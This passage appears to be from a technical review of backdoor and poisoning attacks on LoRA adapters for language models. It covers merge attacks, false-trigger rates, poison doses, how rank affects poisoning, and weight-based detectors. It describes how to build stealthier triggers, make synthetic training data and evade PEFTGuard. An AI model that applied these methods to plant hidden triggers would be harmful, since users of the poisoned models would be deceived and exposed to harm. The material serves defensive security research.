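All of these adapters only choose between "injection" and "benign", and switching between them is a much smaller change than making a model write an insult. A rough calculation shows why the difference may matter. It assumes that training stops once the attacker's answer scores 4 points above the normal one, which gives it a probability of 98%, and that a near miss has a fraction of the trigger's full effect, proportional to its similarity to the trigger. The starting gaps below are invented.

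| Task | Normal lead over attacker's answer | Full push from the trigger | Similarity needed for a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two labels | 2 | 6 | 33% |
| Begin an insult | 10 | 14 | 71% |

A small change in a classifier's scores can flip a label, so a poisoned classifier's trigger is much stronger than it needs to be, and text that vaguely resembles it is enough. A language model is initially very unlikely to write an insult, so a near miss has to resemble the trigger closely to produce one. On this reasoning, an adapter that writes toxic text should have a more exact trigger than a poisoned classifier.

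The FUSION adapter is a reason not to rely on this, because it writes whole sentences yet reacted to most of the 20 rewordings at least 45% of the time. Over-poisoning may explain these reactions, since it pushes the target's score well past the point where training would normally stop. The token-level results are good evidence that an adapter can learn to respond to one part of a trigger, but they can't be used to predict how often a text-writing adapter will respond to a near miss.

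### Reducing false triggers with the causal-guided attack

An attacker who merges adapters can still adjust how easily the trigger fires once training is over. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, by Chen, Sun and colleagues, describes an attack designed to keep the trigger effective while reducing its false alarms. The paper was released in December 2025 and accepted for the 2026 NDSS security conference. Like FUSION, the attack combines a poisoned adapter with a clean published one whose training data the attacker doesn't have.

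The attackers replace the missing data with synthetic examples. A language model writes suitable prompts based on the adapter's public description, and the published adapter generates the responses. To avoid hundreds of near-identical examples, the attackers borrow a software testing method called fuzzing, which alters inputs and keeps those that make a program do something new. Here, an altered example is kept if it activates neurons that earlier examples did not activate. These neurons are the r numbers a LoRA adapter computes between its two small matrices.

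The synthetic datasets had only 330 to 2,517 examples, but clean adapters trained on them matched or beat the published adapters on three of four tasks, and only the chatbot was noticeably worse. Keeping training data private therefore offers little protection against this kind of copying.

Next, the attackers train a poisoned adapter on the synthetic data and estimate how much each neuron in the clean adapter matters for its task. They do this by rescaling one neuron at a time and measuring how far the model's output moves. Neurons with a large effect on the task keep more of their clean weights in the merge, while those with a small effect take more of the poisoned ones. For neuron i, the merged weights are

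merged = λᵢ × clean + (1 − λᵢ) × poisoned

where λᵢ is larger for neurons that matter more. FUSION, by contrast, adds the two adapters at full strength everywhere. The idea is that ordinary task prompts will mostly run through clean weights. The attacker can also raise or lower all the λ values together, which makes the trigger weaker or stronger without any retraining.

Chen and colleagues compared their attack with three baselines. Overpoison trains a heavily poisoned adapter from scratch, Fusion is their adaptation of the FUSION attack, and Two-Step continues training the published adapter on poisoned data. The table shows their attack next to Two-Step. Two of the triggers are topics (Joe Biden for the chatbot and basketball players for the medical adapter), and the rest are fixed phrases.

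| Public adapter | Causal-guided: success | Causal-guided: false triggers | Two-Step: success | Two-Step: false triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety classifier | 82% | 7% | 82% | 15% |
| Chatbot | 78% | 35% | 86% | 78% |
| Remover of personal data | 77% | 18% | 84% | 61% |
| Medical questions | 67% | 34% | 64% | 60% |
| Russian satirical news | 94% | 14% | not tested | not tested |
| Database queries | 94% | 26% | not tested | not tested |

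On the first four adapters, the attack produced 44% to 70% fewer false triggers than Two-Step and 41% to 72% fewer than Overpoison. The last two adapters have no outside baselines. They were compared only with the attack's own poisoned adapter before merging, and false triggers fell by 81% and 60%. These results support a narrower claim than the one in the abstract, which is a 50% to 70% cut compared with the baselines over six adapters.

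Fusion's results contradict the claim on two adapters, the personal-data remover and the medical adapter. Fusion had fewer false triggers there than the causal-guided attack, but its success rates were only 31% and 21%.

### How much the causal weighting adds

A weak trigger will nearly always have few false alarms, so a fair comparison needs attacks with similar success rates. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* includes such a comparison. The researchers merged the same two adapters at three strengths of poison, using a plain weighted average that treats every neuron alike. Each cell shows the success rate / false trigger rate in percent.

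| Merge | Safety classifier | Chatbot | Personal data | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average, weak | 16 / 5 | 13 / 8 | 29 / 2 | 28 / 10 |
| Plain average, medium | 39 / 5 | 52 / 18 | 57 / 14 | 48 / 22 |
| Plain average, strong | 83 / 9 | 80 / 42 | 77 / 32 | 68 / 40 |
| Causal weighting | 82 / 7 | 78 / 35 | 77 / 18 | 67 / 34 |

As the poison gets stronger, the attack succeeds more often and also produces more false triggers. Fusion's results on the personal-data and medical adapters are close to the weak results of plain averaging, which suggests that Fusion diluted the poison too much.

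The last two rows have almost the same success rates, so comparing their false triggers shows what the causal weighting adds. It cuts false triggers by 43% for the personal-data remover and by 15% to 29% for the other three adapters, which is useful but smaller than the headline figure. Much of the rest of the headline improvement seems to come from training the poisoned adapter with the published adapter already loaded, which fitted it to work with that adapter. When the attackers swapped in a Two-Step adapter and merged it the same way, success on the safety classifier dropped from 82% to 27%.

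Even after this improvement, the chatbot is far from stealthy. The attack is meant to make it disparage Joe Biden, and it produced negative text in 35% of tests without the trigger. The poisoned safety classifier did much better, letting harmful content through in 7% of tests without the trigger. The clean version already did so in 5% of the same tests, so poisoning added only about two percentage points.

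### Do benchmark rates predict ordinary use?

The chatbot's 35% false trigger rate and the sub-1% rates from 2023 measure different things. Chen and colleagues included deliberate near misses in their test, such as part of the trigger sentence or, for the Biden trigger, a different public figure such as Kamala Harris, Barack Obama or Elon Musk. If a chatbot that should insult only Biden insults Obama, they count it as a false trigger. The 2023 tests would have caught this only if they happened to include a question about Obama. Some of the gap must come from the prompts, though nobody has run both attacks on the same set.

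Dong and colleagues found that near misses were a particular problem for FUSION. They had four language models each write 150 prompts that requested information, which made the prompts closer in meaning to the trigger. On these 600 prompts, a FUSION adapter on Vicuna-33B produced the attacker's keyword 3.67% of the time, compared with at most 0.19% on ordinary test prompts for FUSION adapters of that size. The baseline adapter of the same size never produced the keyword, and POLISHED produced it about 1% of the time, which was also its highest rate on ordinary prompts.

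All 22 of FUSION's false triggers came from the 150 prompts written by Yi-34B-chat, one of the four models that wrote prompts. Its prompts often contained phrases such as "detailed information on". The false trigger rate was 14.7% for those prompts and zero for the other 450, so a small difference in writing style determined whether the adapter appeared to misfire.

People also differ in how they write, so one adapter can have a different false trigger rate for each user. Suppose one user never writes prompts in the Yi style and another does so one time in ten (an invented share). With a rate of 0.19% on ordinary prompts and 14.7% on Yi-style ones, the second user's overall rate is

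0.1 × 14.7% + 0.9 × 0.19% ≈ 1.6%

Over 100 prompts, the first user has about a 17% chance of seeing the target output at least once, and the second about 81%. A benchmark gives a fair estimate only for users whose prompts resemble the benchmark's.

Small tests also leave the false-alarm rate uncertain. If none of n independent prompts sets off the trigger, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. For the 100 unrelated commands given to the poisoned agent, that means up to 3% of such commands could cause an unwanted download. More prompts would narrow the range, but even thousands of unrelated ones would miss a problem that appears only with prompts that resemble the trigger.

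A false trigger rate also doesn't count people who use the exact trigger by accident. This matters most when the attacker picks a natural phrase. Chen and colleagues showed 34 people five inputs at a time and asked them to pick the one with a trigger. Participants found the original trigger for the personal-data remover 97% of the time. When the researchers replaced it with an ordinary sentence referring readers to an official website, participants found it 44% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The attack's success rate fell only slightly, from 82% to 80%.

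Many genuine documents contain a sentence like that. If someone uses the poisoned adapter to remove names and addresses from one, the adapter may leave them in, and researchers running an experiment would count this as a successful attack, not a false alarm. To estimate how often ordinary users would get the target output, researchers would also need to know how often the trigger appears in everyday text.

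## How many poisoned examples are needed

Published figures for how many poisoned examples an attacker must slip into someone else's dataset to compromise a LoRA adapter range from about ten to about three thousand, or from roughly 1% of the training set to 30%. Much of that range comes from differences in what the attacker wanted the model to write and in how the adapter was trained.

### Doses reported for LoRA adapters

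The table gives each share relative to the original training set. Dong and colleagues replaced clean examples with poisoned ones, while *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* added poisoned examples to the clean set. The 2024 study by Liu and colleagues reports only a share of 1% to 2%, so its counts in the table are calculated from that share.

| Study | Base model | Training set | Poisoned examples | Share | Target output | Success |
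|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues, baseline | LLaMA | 9,846 | 2,954 | 30% | fixed sentence with a link | near 100% |
| Dong and colleagues, baseline | LLaMA 13B | 9,846 | 492 | 5% | fixed sentence with a link | about 50% |
| Dong and colleagues, FUSION | LLaMA 13B | 9,846 | 492 | 5% | fixed sentence with a link | near 100% |
| Liu and colleagues, coding | Llama-2-7B | about 20,000 | 200–400 | 1–2% | brand name | 85% |
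| Liu and colleagues, maths | Llama-2-7B | about 800 | 8–16 | 1–2% | brand name | 92.5% |
| *Token-Level Generalization* | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 546 | 23 | 4.2% | wrong label | 92% |
| *Token-Level Generalization* | Qwen 2.5 7B | 546 | 15 | 2.7% | wrong label | 96% |
| *Token-Level Generalization* | Llama 3.2 1B | 546 | 25 | 4.6% | wrong label | 71% |

Dong and colleagues report that the baseline attack needs a poisoning ratio of 30% to succeed reliably (first row). They also report that FUSION, at a ratio of 5%, raised the keyword rate on the 13B model to nearly 100% from about 50%, which is apparently the baseline's result at the same ratio. FUSION therefore needed only 492 poisoned examples, while the baseline needed up to six times as many on the same data and with an adapter of the same rank.

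A higher poisoning ratio did not always make FUSION more effective. On the 33B model, the attack produced the attacker's link in about 84% of answers at a ratio of 5% and 81% at 10%. In many of the failures, the model began the target sentence but didn't finish the link. Counting the opening words alone as success raises the rates to 96% and 93%. Dong and colleagues shortened the training at the higher ratio, so the two results differ in both poisoning ratio and training length.

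The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on where the trigger and target appear. The baseline worked better with both at the start than at the end, probably because a model that puts the target last has to write a whole answer first, and that answer varies.

The 2024 study used the smallest amounts of poisoned data. Its adapters mentioned Amazon when users asked about OpenAI. If the maths adapter really learned this from 8 to 16 examples, that may be because a maths dataset doesn't teach the ordinary answer to a question about OpenAI. The two success rates differ by only three answers, since they match 34 and 37 out of 40. The same small share of poisoned examples also biased the coding adapter against Joe Biden, lowering its average positivity about him from 73 to 30 on a scale of 100.

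### How success rises with the dose

The token-level preprint has the most detailed measurements. The researcher added between 3 and 50 poisoned examples to the classifier's 546 clean ones, then counted how often the trigger made the adapter label an injection "benign" on 60 test prompts. Results marked with an asterisk come from one training run, and the others are averages of three.

| Poisoned examples | Share of clean set | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
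|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5% | 0%* | 6% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 0%* | 26% |
| 7 | 1.3% | not tested | 66% |
| 10 | 1.8% | 2%* | 85% |
| 15 | 2.7% | 31% | 96% |
| 20 | 3.7% | 73% | 100%* |
| 23 | 4.2% | 92% | not tested |
| 25 | 4.6% | 100%* | 100%* |
| 50 | 9.2% | 100%* | 100%* |

On the smaller model, with ten poisoned examples, the trigger worked on one prompt in 60, the same as for a clean adapter. With 23, it worked on 92% of prompts. (The preprint's introduction describes 25 examples as 4.2% of the training set, but that percentage fits 23.) Accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed between about 94% and 97% throughout, so it did not show that the backdoor had started to work.

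In the steep part of the curve, results vary widely between runs. With 20 to 22 poisoned examples, the standard deviation between runs was 16 to 22 percentage points, while sampling error from a 60-prompt test would produce only about 6. The researcher concludes that some injections make better poisoned examples than others. That is plausible, but each new run also changed the adapter's starting weights and the order of the examples, so any of these three factors could explain the spread.

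A model that has to write an insult may need more poisoned examples than a classifier that only switches labels, so these counts do not predict how many are needed for toxic text. The adapter was also trained on each example between five and six times, so its 23 poisoned examples amount to about 130 exposures. This matters when comparing them with studies that use each example only once.

### Count or fraction

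If an attack's success depends on the fraction of training examples that are poisoned, larger datasets are harder to poison. One hundred poisoned examples make up 1% of a dataset of 10,000 but only 0.1% of a dataset of 100,000, so the attacker would need 1,000 to poison the larger one equally well. If success depends on the number of poisoned examples instead, 100 would work equally well in both.

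In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a nonsense trigger followed the request, and to refuse otherwise. The training sets contained 1,000 to 100,000 harmless instructions, mixed at random with varying numbers of poisoned examples. They trained each model on its set once. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and a hundredfold increase in harmless data made very little difference. The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's commercial service.

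They don't mention LoRA when describing the Llama set-up, and customers of a commercial service can't see how it changes the weights. The experiments are good evidence about fine-tuning in general, but only indirect evidence about adapters. The adapter studies in the table can't settle the question either. Dong and colleagues and the token-level researcher varied the amount of poisoned data but kept the original dataset the same size. The 2024 study compared two dataset sizes, but it kept the share of poisoned examples roughly the same and also changed the task.

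Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples needed also stays nearly constant across model sizes in pretraining, the much longer first stage in which a model learns from general text. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted documents that taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger. At every size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Later instruction training removed these backdoors, so the result doesn't show that 250 web pages can poison a finished chatbot.

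### Why extra clean data may not dilute the poison

The toy layer used earlier to explain a rank-one trigger shows how the number of poisoned examples could matter more than their fraction of the training data. Its third input is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. A training step changes the weight on an input in proportion to that input's value, so clean examples, where the third input is 0, don't change its weight, however many there are.

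In a real model, clean examples overlap slightly with the trigger. Suppose each poisoned example strengthens the trigger by g, and each clean example weakens it by sg, where s is a small overlap. After k poisoned and n clean examples, the net push is

g(k − sn)

With s = 0.001 (an invented value), 10,000 clean examples cancel 10 poisoned ones, and 100,000 cancel 100. An attacker with 100 poisoned examples would succeed on the smaller dataset and fail on the larger. The formula probably overestimates the dilution, because a clean example has little effect on training once the model answers it correctly.

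The main reservation about the fine-tuning result is that the kind of clean data matters. Souly and colleagues increased the number of harmless instructions, which have little in common with a harmful request followed by a nonsense phrase. The examples most likely to counteract the backdoor are harmful requests paired with refusals. The researchers always used equal numbers of these refusals and poisoned examples, so they did not test whether 100 poisoned examples would still work against 10,000 refusals.

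Training length also matters. Souly and colleagues trained their models on each example once, so a larger dataset meant longer training. Someone training an adapter may instead stop after a fixed number of examples, regardless of the dataset's size. The next table compares the two approaches, with the fixed number set at 10,000.

| Training set | Poisoned examples in it | Share | Poisoned examples seen in one full pass | Poisoned examples seen in 10,000 draws |
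|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 100 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.1% | 100 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% | 1,000 | 100 |

If training makes one full pass through the dataset, adding clean data does not change how many poisoned examples the model sees. But if training runs for a fixed number of steps, the model sees fewer poisoned examples as their share of the data falls, so a large clean dataset does protect the user. Anyone who claims that only the number of poisoned examples in the dataset matters should therefore specify how long training lasts.

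Souly and colleagues also found that the order of the examples matters. When they put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, 20 were enough. When they put them at the end, 20 failed but 100 or more worked very well. This is surprising because the most recent examples should have the strongest effect. The researchers suspect that clean fine-tuning makes the model harder to poison with a few examples, but they have no good explanation. Clean training after the poison also weakened the backdoor, and its success rate fell to nearly zero after 100,000 further examples. The finding that a near-constant number of poisoned examples is enough therefore applies to poison spread evenly through training.

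In a separate pretraining test, the model needed more poisoned examples when they made up a larger share of each batch, the group of examples used for a single update to the weights. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of updates that include poison. If the same is true of adapters, a test with a heavily poisoned dataset will give a higher count than the minimum needed.

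### Does a low rank make poisoning harder?

Dong and colleagues conjecture that a small proportion of poisoned data influences a model's output less when training a LoRA adapter than when training the full model, because the adapter has far fewer trainable parameters. They used rank 8 in their own attacks and say that a higher rank would have made those attacks stronger.

Their own results show that a small parameter count can't be the main reason the baseline needed a poisoning ratio of 30%. FUSION needed far fewer poisoned examples on the 13B model with adapters of the same rank. On ChatGLM2, the baseline succeeded more than 90% of the time with 100 poisoned medical examples, or 1% of the set. The loss function, the data and the base model all had a large effect at rank 8.

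Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, give a theoretical argument for the conjecture. They ask how much a training step on one input v changes a layer's output for another input u. Under full fine-tuning, the change is proportional to

v · u

At the start of LoRA training, it is proportional to

(Bv) · (Bu)

where B is the matrix that reduces an input to r numbers. (Liang and colleagues call this matrix A.) Any part of the input that B discards has no influence. They prove that, for very wide layers and the usual small starting values in B, a step on an input changes the output for that same input less under LoRA than under full fine-tuning. They infer that an attacker has fewer directions in which to hide a trigger.

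B shrinks the effect of useful examples as well as poisoned ones, and whoever trains the adapter will usually compensate with a higher learning rate, which weakens the argument. Liang and colleagues trained their low-rank adapters with a learning rate ten times that of full fine-tuning. Their proof also treats the relationship between inputs as fixed, although B changes during training. They acknowledge this limit when they explain why one of their predictions held only weakly.

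The main experiments used BERT-large, a language model from 2018, on six tasks with two possible labels each. The attack added a marker to some training texts and changed those texts' labels. LoRA resisted the backdoor better than full fine-tuning on most tasks, by up to 30%, and about equally well on one. Higher-rank adapters, up to rank 512, were easier to backdoor.

However, LoRA lost more accuracy than full fine-tuning when Liang and colleagues flipped labels at random to degrade the model without a trigger. On one task, the damage was much worse below rank 16. The researchers recommend the lowest rank that still performs the task adequately, but only as protection against backdoors. The comparison between ranks is uneven because they trained the high-rank adapters at the smaller learning rate used for full fine-tuning.

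The token-level preprint tested rank on a newer model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B. With 25 poisoned examples, the trigger worked 53% of the time at rank 8, and the three runs differed by about three percentage points. At ranks 16 and 32 it worked every time, although the figure for rank 16 comes from a single run. Accuracy on ordinary prompts was nearly the same at all three ranks.

Halving the rank from 16 to 8 lowered the rate from 100% to 53%. Removing six poisoned examples had about the same effect, since 19 examples at rank 16 gave 56%. An attacker could therefore probably offset the lower rank by adding a few more examples. The rank-8 adapter probably had enough capacity to learn the trigger, since it has about 9 million trainable parameters. It may have learned more slowly, in which case longer training would also close the gap. The researcher trained every adapter for the same number of steps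 and did not test this.

### Larger base models offer no protection

The evidence mostly suggests that larger models need fewer poisoned examples. In the token-level preprint, the 7B version of Qwen needed 15 examples to pass 90%, and the 1.5B version needed 23. The difference was greatest at low doses, where ten examples gave 85% on the larger model and almost nothing on the smaller one.

The preprint's summary reports 58% on the larger model with five examples, but that was the highest of three runs. The other two reached 3% and 15%. The two models' adapters also differ in size, because an adapter's parameter count grows with the width of the layers. At the same rank, the 7B model's adapter is more than twice as large, so some of the extra vulnerability may come from the adapter.

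Dong and colleagues also found the smallest LLaMA the hardest to poison. They suggest that it had learned its pretraining data more thoroughly for its size, which made it less likely to pick up new associations. The 7B and 13B models were trained on the same trillion tokens and the 33B model on 1.4 trillion, so the 7B model had the most text per parameter of the three. But ChatGLM2, with 6 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, had even more, so by this explanation it should have been the hardest to poison, yet it was the easiest. ChatGLM2 also differed in architecture and language, so the result neither refutes nor supports the idea.

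Changing the model family can make the outcome less predictable. With 25 poisoned examples on Llama 3.2 1B, the attack succeeded about 30% of the time in one run and roughly 70% to 97% of the time in the other two. With the same number of examples on Qwen 1.5B, it succeeded every time in the only run.

In Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments, larger models were trained on much more clean text but needed no more poisoned documents. Either the extra text diluted the poison very little, or the larger models made up for the dilution by learning faster from each poisoned document.

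### Who has to care about the dose

The number of poisoned examples needed matters most to an attacker who can only contribute data. If that number is nearly constant for adapters too, 100 poisoned rows in a dataset of 100,000 could be enough, and a curator who checks 1,000 random rows would expect to see only one of them. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 attack by Wan and colleagues on T5, an older language model, in which as few as 100 poisoned examples gave arbitrary phrases a negative meaning. This effect is close to the slanted text a political or commercial attacker would want.

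Twenty poisoned examples that work in one setup could fail with a different rank, base model or length of training, none of which this attacker controls. If one training run in three fails, as happened on Llama 3.2 1B, the attacker's single attempt has a one in three chance of leaving a weak backdoor. Adding more examples gives the attacker a margin for error but makes the poison easier to notice.

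An attacker who trains the adapter can repeat the run, and three independent attempts with the same failure rate would all fail only about 4% of the time. The attacker can also choose any poisoning ratio, including the baseline's 30%. The 2,954 examples are ordinary training pairs with fixed text pasted in.

Side effects limit how high the poisoning ratio can usefully go. Dong and colleagues found that the similarity between the baseline model's answers and reference answers barely changed between ratios of 1% and 50%. But the baseline attack on the software agent weakened at 50%, and a ratio of 100% can falsely trigger the backdoor on more than 90% of clean prompts. For their text attacks, Dong and colleagues consider 5% or 10% enough to combine a high success rate with stealth.

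An attacker who merges a poisoned adapter with a popular one trains the poisoned adapter on its own dataset, so they can choose the proportion of poisoned examples regardless of the size of the popular adapter's training set. The strength of the poison also depends on how much weight the poisoned adapter gets in the merge. In Chen and colleagues' plain averages for the safety classifier, increasing that weight alone raised the trigger's success rate from 16% to 83%, with no additional poisoned examples.

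## Detecting a poisoned adapter before it is used

Someone who wants to check a stranger's adapter can inspect its weights, or run it on test prompts and look for odd answers. Dong and colleagues tried both on their own poisoned LLaMA adapters and concluded that neither was dependable. Several later detectors have perfect or nearly perfect scores, but mostly on adapters made the same way as those used to build the detector.

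### Two tests that failed on LLaMA adapters

The weight test used singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns the vector (1, 1) into (3, 3), three times as long, and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. It stretches every other direction by a factor between 1 and 3, so its singular values are 3 and 1. A rank-r adapter's update to each matrix has at most r nonzero singular values.

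Dong and colleagues suspected that a link between trigger and target would produce an unusual largest singular value. For each adapter, they plotted the largest singular value of the query correction against that of the value correction, at shallow, middle and deep layers. Their poisoned adapters formed a tight cluster, while clean adapters downloaded from Hugging Face were widely scattered. However, clean adapters trained with the same settings as the poisoned ones also fell in the cluster. The clustering reflected the training settings, so rejecting every adapter in the cluster would also have meant rejecting clean ones.

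The prompt test assumes that the inspector knows the trigger is some kind of request for information, but not how it is worded. The inspector runs many such requests and rejects the adapter if the share of unexpected answers is too high. The 600 prompts that revealed FUSION's near misses came from this test. The table shows how many of the 600 answers contained the attacker's keyword, calculated from the published percentages.

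| Attack | 7B model | 33B model |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 0 |
| POLISHED | 4 | 6 |
| FUSION (on Vicuna) | 4 | 22 |

The highest rate is only 3.67%, and the other five are 1% or less, which is close to the false trigger rates on ordinary prompts. A threshold on the rate would miss most of these adapters. It may be better to look for any harmful output. Five of the six adapters produced the keyword at least once, and one phishing link in 600 answers would be enough to reject an adapter if the inspector noticed it. Dong and colleagues could search for their own keyword, but a real inspector must recognise the target output without knowing what it is. An inspector would notice an insult but might miss a recommendation for the wrong drug.

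FUSION's successful prompts also shared phrases close in meaning to the trigger. Dong and colleagues suggest that an inspector could keep rewording these prompts until they find the exact trigger, but they didn't try it.

### PEFTGuard: a classifier trained on other adapters

Sun and colleagues gave the weights to a neural network and let it learn the difference between clean and poisoned adapters. Their detector, PEFTGuard, takes three steps to build:

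1. Train many clean and poisoned adapters for one base model, using samples of the same task data.
2. Multiply out each adapter's small matrices, so that the corrections have the same size whatever the rank, and stack the query and value corrections from every layer into one block of numbers.
3. Train a network to label each block as clean or poisoned. Its first layer compresses the block, and the later layers make the decision.

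For Llama-2-7B, the block contains 64 matrices of 4096 by 4096, or just over a billion numbers in total. A base model with different dimensions needs a new classifier.

The adapters came from PADBench, which Sun and colleagues built for this purpose. In one of its two toxic sets, the trigger is a single odd word, and in the other it is a sentence naming a football club. Triggers in the second set vary in how often they work. Sun and colleagues deliberately kept the weak ones because an adapter that only sometimes produces abusive text still does harm. Most of the other attacks make the model misclassify news items or film reviews. Their triggers are a rare word, a fixed sentence, a particular sentence structure or a biblical style of writing.

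PEFTGuard classified 98% to 100% of adapters correctly when it had been trained on the same attack, including 100% on both toxic sets. An older detector, which relies on the model's internal response to test inputs, classified 51% of adapters correctly on the football-club set.

PEFTGuard was much less accurate on attacks it had not been trained on. Sun and colleagues trained it on each of the four news attacks in turn and tested it on the other three, which gives 12 pairings. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. PEFTGuard's accuracy was between 50% and 64% in 11 pairings and 95% in the other.

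The network had still learned something useful, since its AUC ranged from 0.66 to 0.99 across the 12 pairings. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned adapter gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One pairing had an AUC of 0.965 but an accuracy of only 64%, because the network ranked the adapters well but put the cut-off in the wrong place. A good ranking is little help to a user with a single adapter to check, who needs a working cut-off. Training on three attacks together, with some changes to the method, raised accuracy on the fourth to 90–95%.

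Sun and colleagues also considered an attacker who trains a copy of PEFTGuard and adjusts poisoned film-review adapters to evade detection. Random noise never worked, but targeted adjustments did. Sun and colleagues argue that these adjustments damage the adapter too much to be worthwhile. That is true of the strongest ones, but in one milder setting 65% of the adapters passed as clean, accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed at 97%, and the trigger still worked 79% of the time on average. Some of the adapters that passed may have lost their trigger, so the share that both evaded detection and still worked could be below 65%. Even so, these figures don't support calling the detector highly robust.

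### Five statistics for each attention matrix

A much smaller description of an adapter may be enough. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, reduce each adapter to 20 numbers. Their February 2026 detector examines layer 21 and computes five statistics for each of the four attention corrections (query, key, value and output). For a correction ΔW with singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σᵣ, write pⱼ for σⱼ divided by the sum of all the singular values. The statistics are:

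- the largest singular value, σ₁
- the Frobenius norm, √(σ₁² + … + σᵣ²), which equals the square root of the sum of the squared entries and measures the overall size of the correction
- the concentration, p₁, which is the largest singular value's share of the total
- the entropy, −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ, which is low when a few directions dominate
- the kurtosis of the entries, which is the average fourth power of their distance from the mean, divided by the square of their variance, and is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest

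The next table works these out for three small matrices, using natural logarithms.

| Rows of the matrix | σ₁ | σ₂ | Norm | Concentration | Entropy | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), (1, 2) | 3 | 1 | 3.16 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 1 |
| (3, 0), (0, 1) | 3 | 1 | 3.16 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 2 |
| (2, 0), (0, 2) | 2 | 2 | 2.83 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1 |

The matrices in the top two rows have the same singular values, so only kurtosis differs between them. The matrix in the bottom row stretches all directions equally, which lowers the concentration and raises the entropy. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expect a backdoor to do the opposite. A trigger that leads to one fixed answer is a simple rule, and they argue that it should dominate the correction and show up in a few strong directions.

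The calculation is cheap because it avoids finding the singular values of a huge matrix. In the notation used for adapters above, ΔW = AᵀB, with the scaling constant folded in. One can write Aᵀ = Q₁R₁ and Bᵀ = Q₂R₂, where the columns of each Q are perpendicular and have length 1, and each R is an r by r matrix. Then

ΔW = Q₁(R₁R₂ᵀ)Q₂ᵀ

Multiplying by the Q matrices doesn't change the relevant lengths, so ΔW has the same non-zero singular values as R₁R₂ᵀ, which is 16 by 16 at rank 16. Only the kurtosis requires computing the full ΔW.

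Logistic regression then turns the 20 numbers into a score between 0 and 1. After rescaling each statistic to a common range, it computes

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁z₁ + … + w₂₀z₂₀))

where the z values are the rescaled statistics, and training chooses the weights w and the constant b. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters per model family for fitting the score and setting the cut-off. They then tested 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters per family, on Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B, and classified every one correctly.

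No single statistic separated poisoned adapters from clean ones well in every family. The largest singular value and the norm were weak on their own, with average AUCs from 0.57 to 0.65, which is consistent with the earlier plot's failure. The other three ranged from 0.75 to 0.98, and the best one differed by family.

The weights sometimes revealed the target output too. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues translated the strongest direction of the output correction into a ranked list of words on Llama. The target word ranked around fifth on average when 5% of the training data was poisoned, but it was usually missing from the top 20 when only 1% was. Their target was one fixed word, so it's unclear whether the method would reveal anything about an adapter trained on many different insults.

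The perfect score comes from a narrow test. The test set used the same two triggers as the training set, a rare token and a short phrase. The adapters in the test also appear to change attention only in the layer the detector examines, whereas ordinary adapters change many layers. The paper names the tasks used to train the clean adapters but not the ordinary data used to train the poisoned ones, so some of the separation could come from a difference in tasks. With only 50 clean test adapters per family, seeing no false alarms is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

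### Norms across the whole adapter

The May 2026 preprint *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* tests a simpler statistic on adapters that change every layer. Each of its poisoned prompt-injection classifiers corrects 196 matrices, seven in each of the 28 layers of Qwen 2.5 1.5B. For each m by n correction, the researcher divided the Frobenius norm by √(mn). This gives the root mean square of the entries, so corrections of different shapes can be compared. The adapter's score is the standard deviation of these 196 values.

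For the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), the value is 3.16 / 2 = 1.58. If the three matrices in the table above made up a complete adapter, their values would be 1.58, 1.58 and 1.41, and the score would be about 0.08.

All 30 poisoned adapters scored higher (1.062 to 1.119, in units of 10⁻⁴) than all four clean ones (1.024 to 1.052). If poisoning had no effect on the score, the four clean adapters would have the four lowest scores by chance only once in 46,376 times. The difference is almost certainly real, but four clean adapters are too few to estimate the false alarm rate. Zero false alarms out of four is compatible with a true rate of up to 53%, and the researcher set the threshold using those same four adapters.

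It is also unclear what the score measures. Three other adapters, trained with 3, 5 and 10 poisoned examples, scored above every clean adapter, although their triggers worked on at most 2% of prompts. A high score might therefore reflect a few training examples that contradict the rest. If so, an adapter trained on unpoisoned data with some wrong labels could also score high, but the researcher did not test this.

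The preprint's results also contradict the reasoning behind the February detector. Measures of overall size worked best, while measures of how far a few singular values dominate did little better than chance, with AUCs of 0.52 to 0.64. The results may differ because an adapter confined to one layer must contain the whole backdoor in that layer, while a full adapter can spread it over many matrices, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

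On the 7B version of Qwen, the norm score barely separated poisoned adapters from clean ones, with an AUC of 0.65. The best of the 19 weight statistics tested reached an AUC of 0.70 and caught 9 of 19 poisoned adapters without a false alarm. The random starting weights affected the norm score more than the poison did. Poisoning shifted the average score by about four standard deviations of the clean adapters' scores on the small model, but by only about a quarter of a standard deviation on the 7B model.

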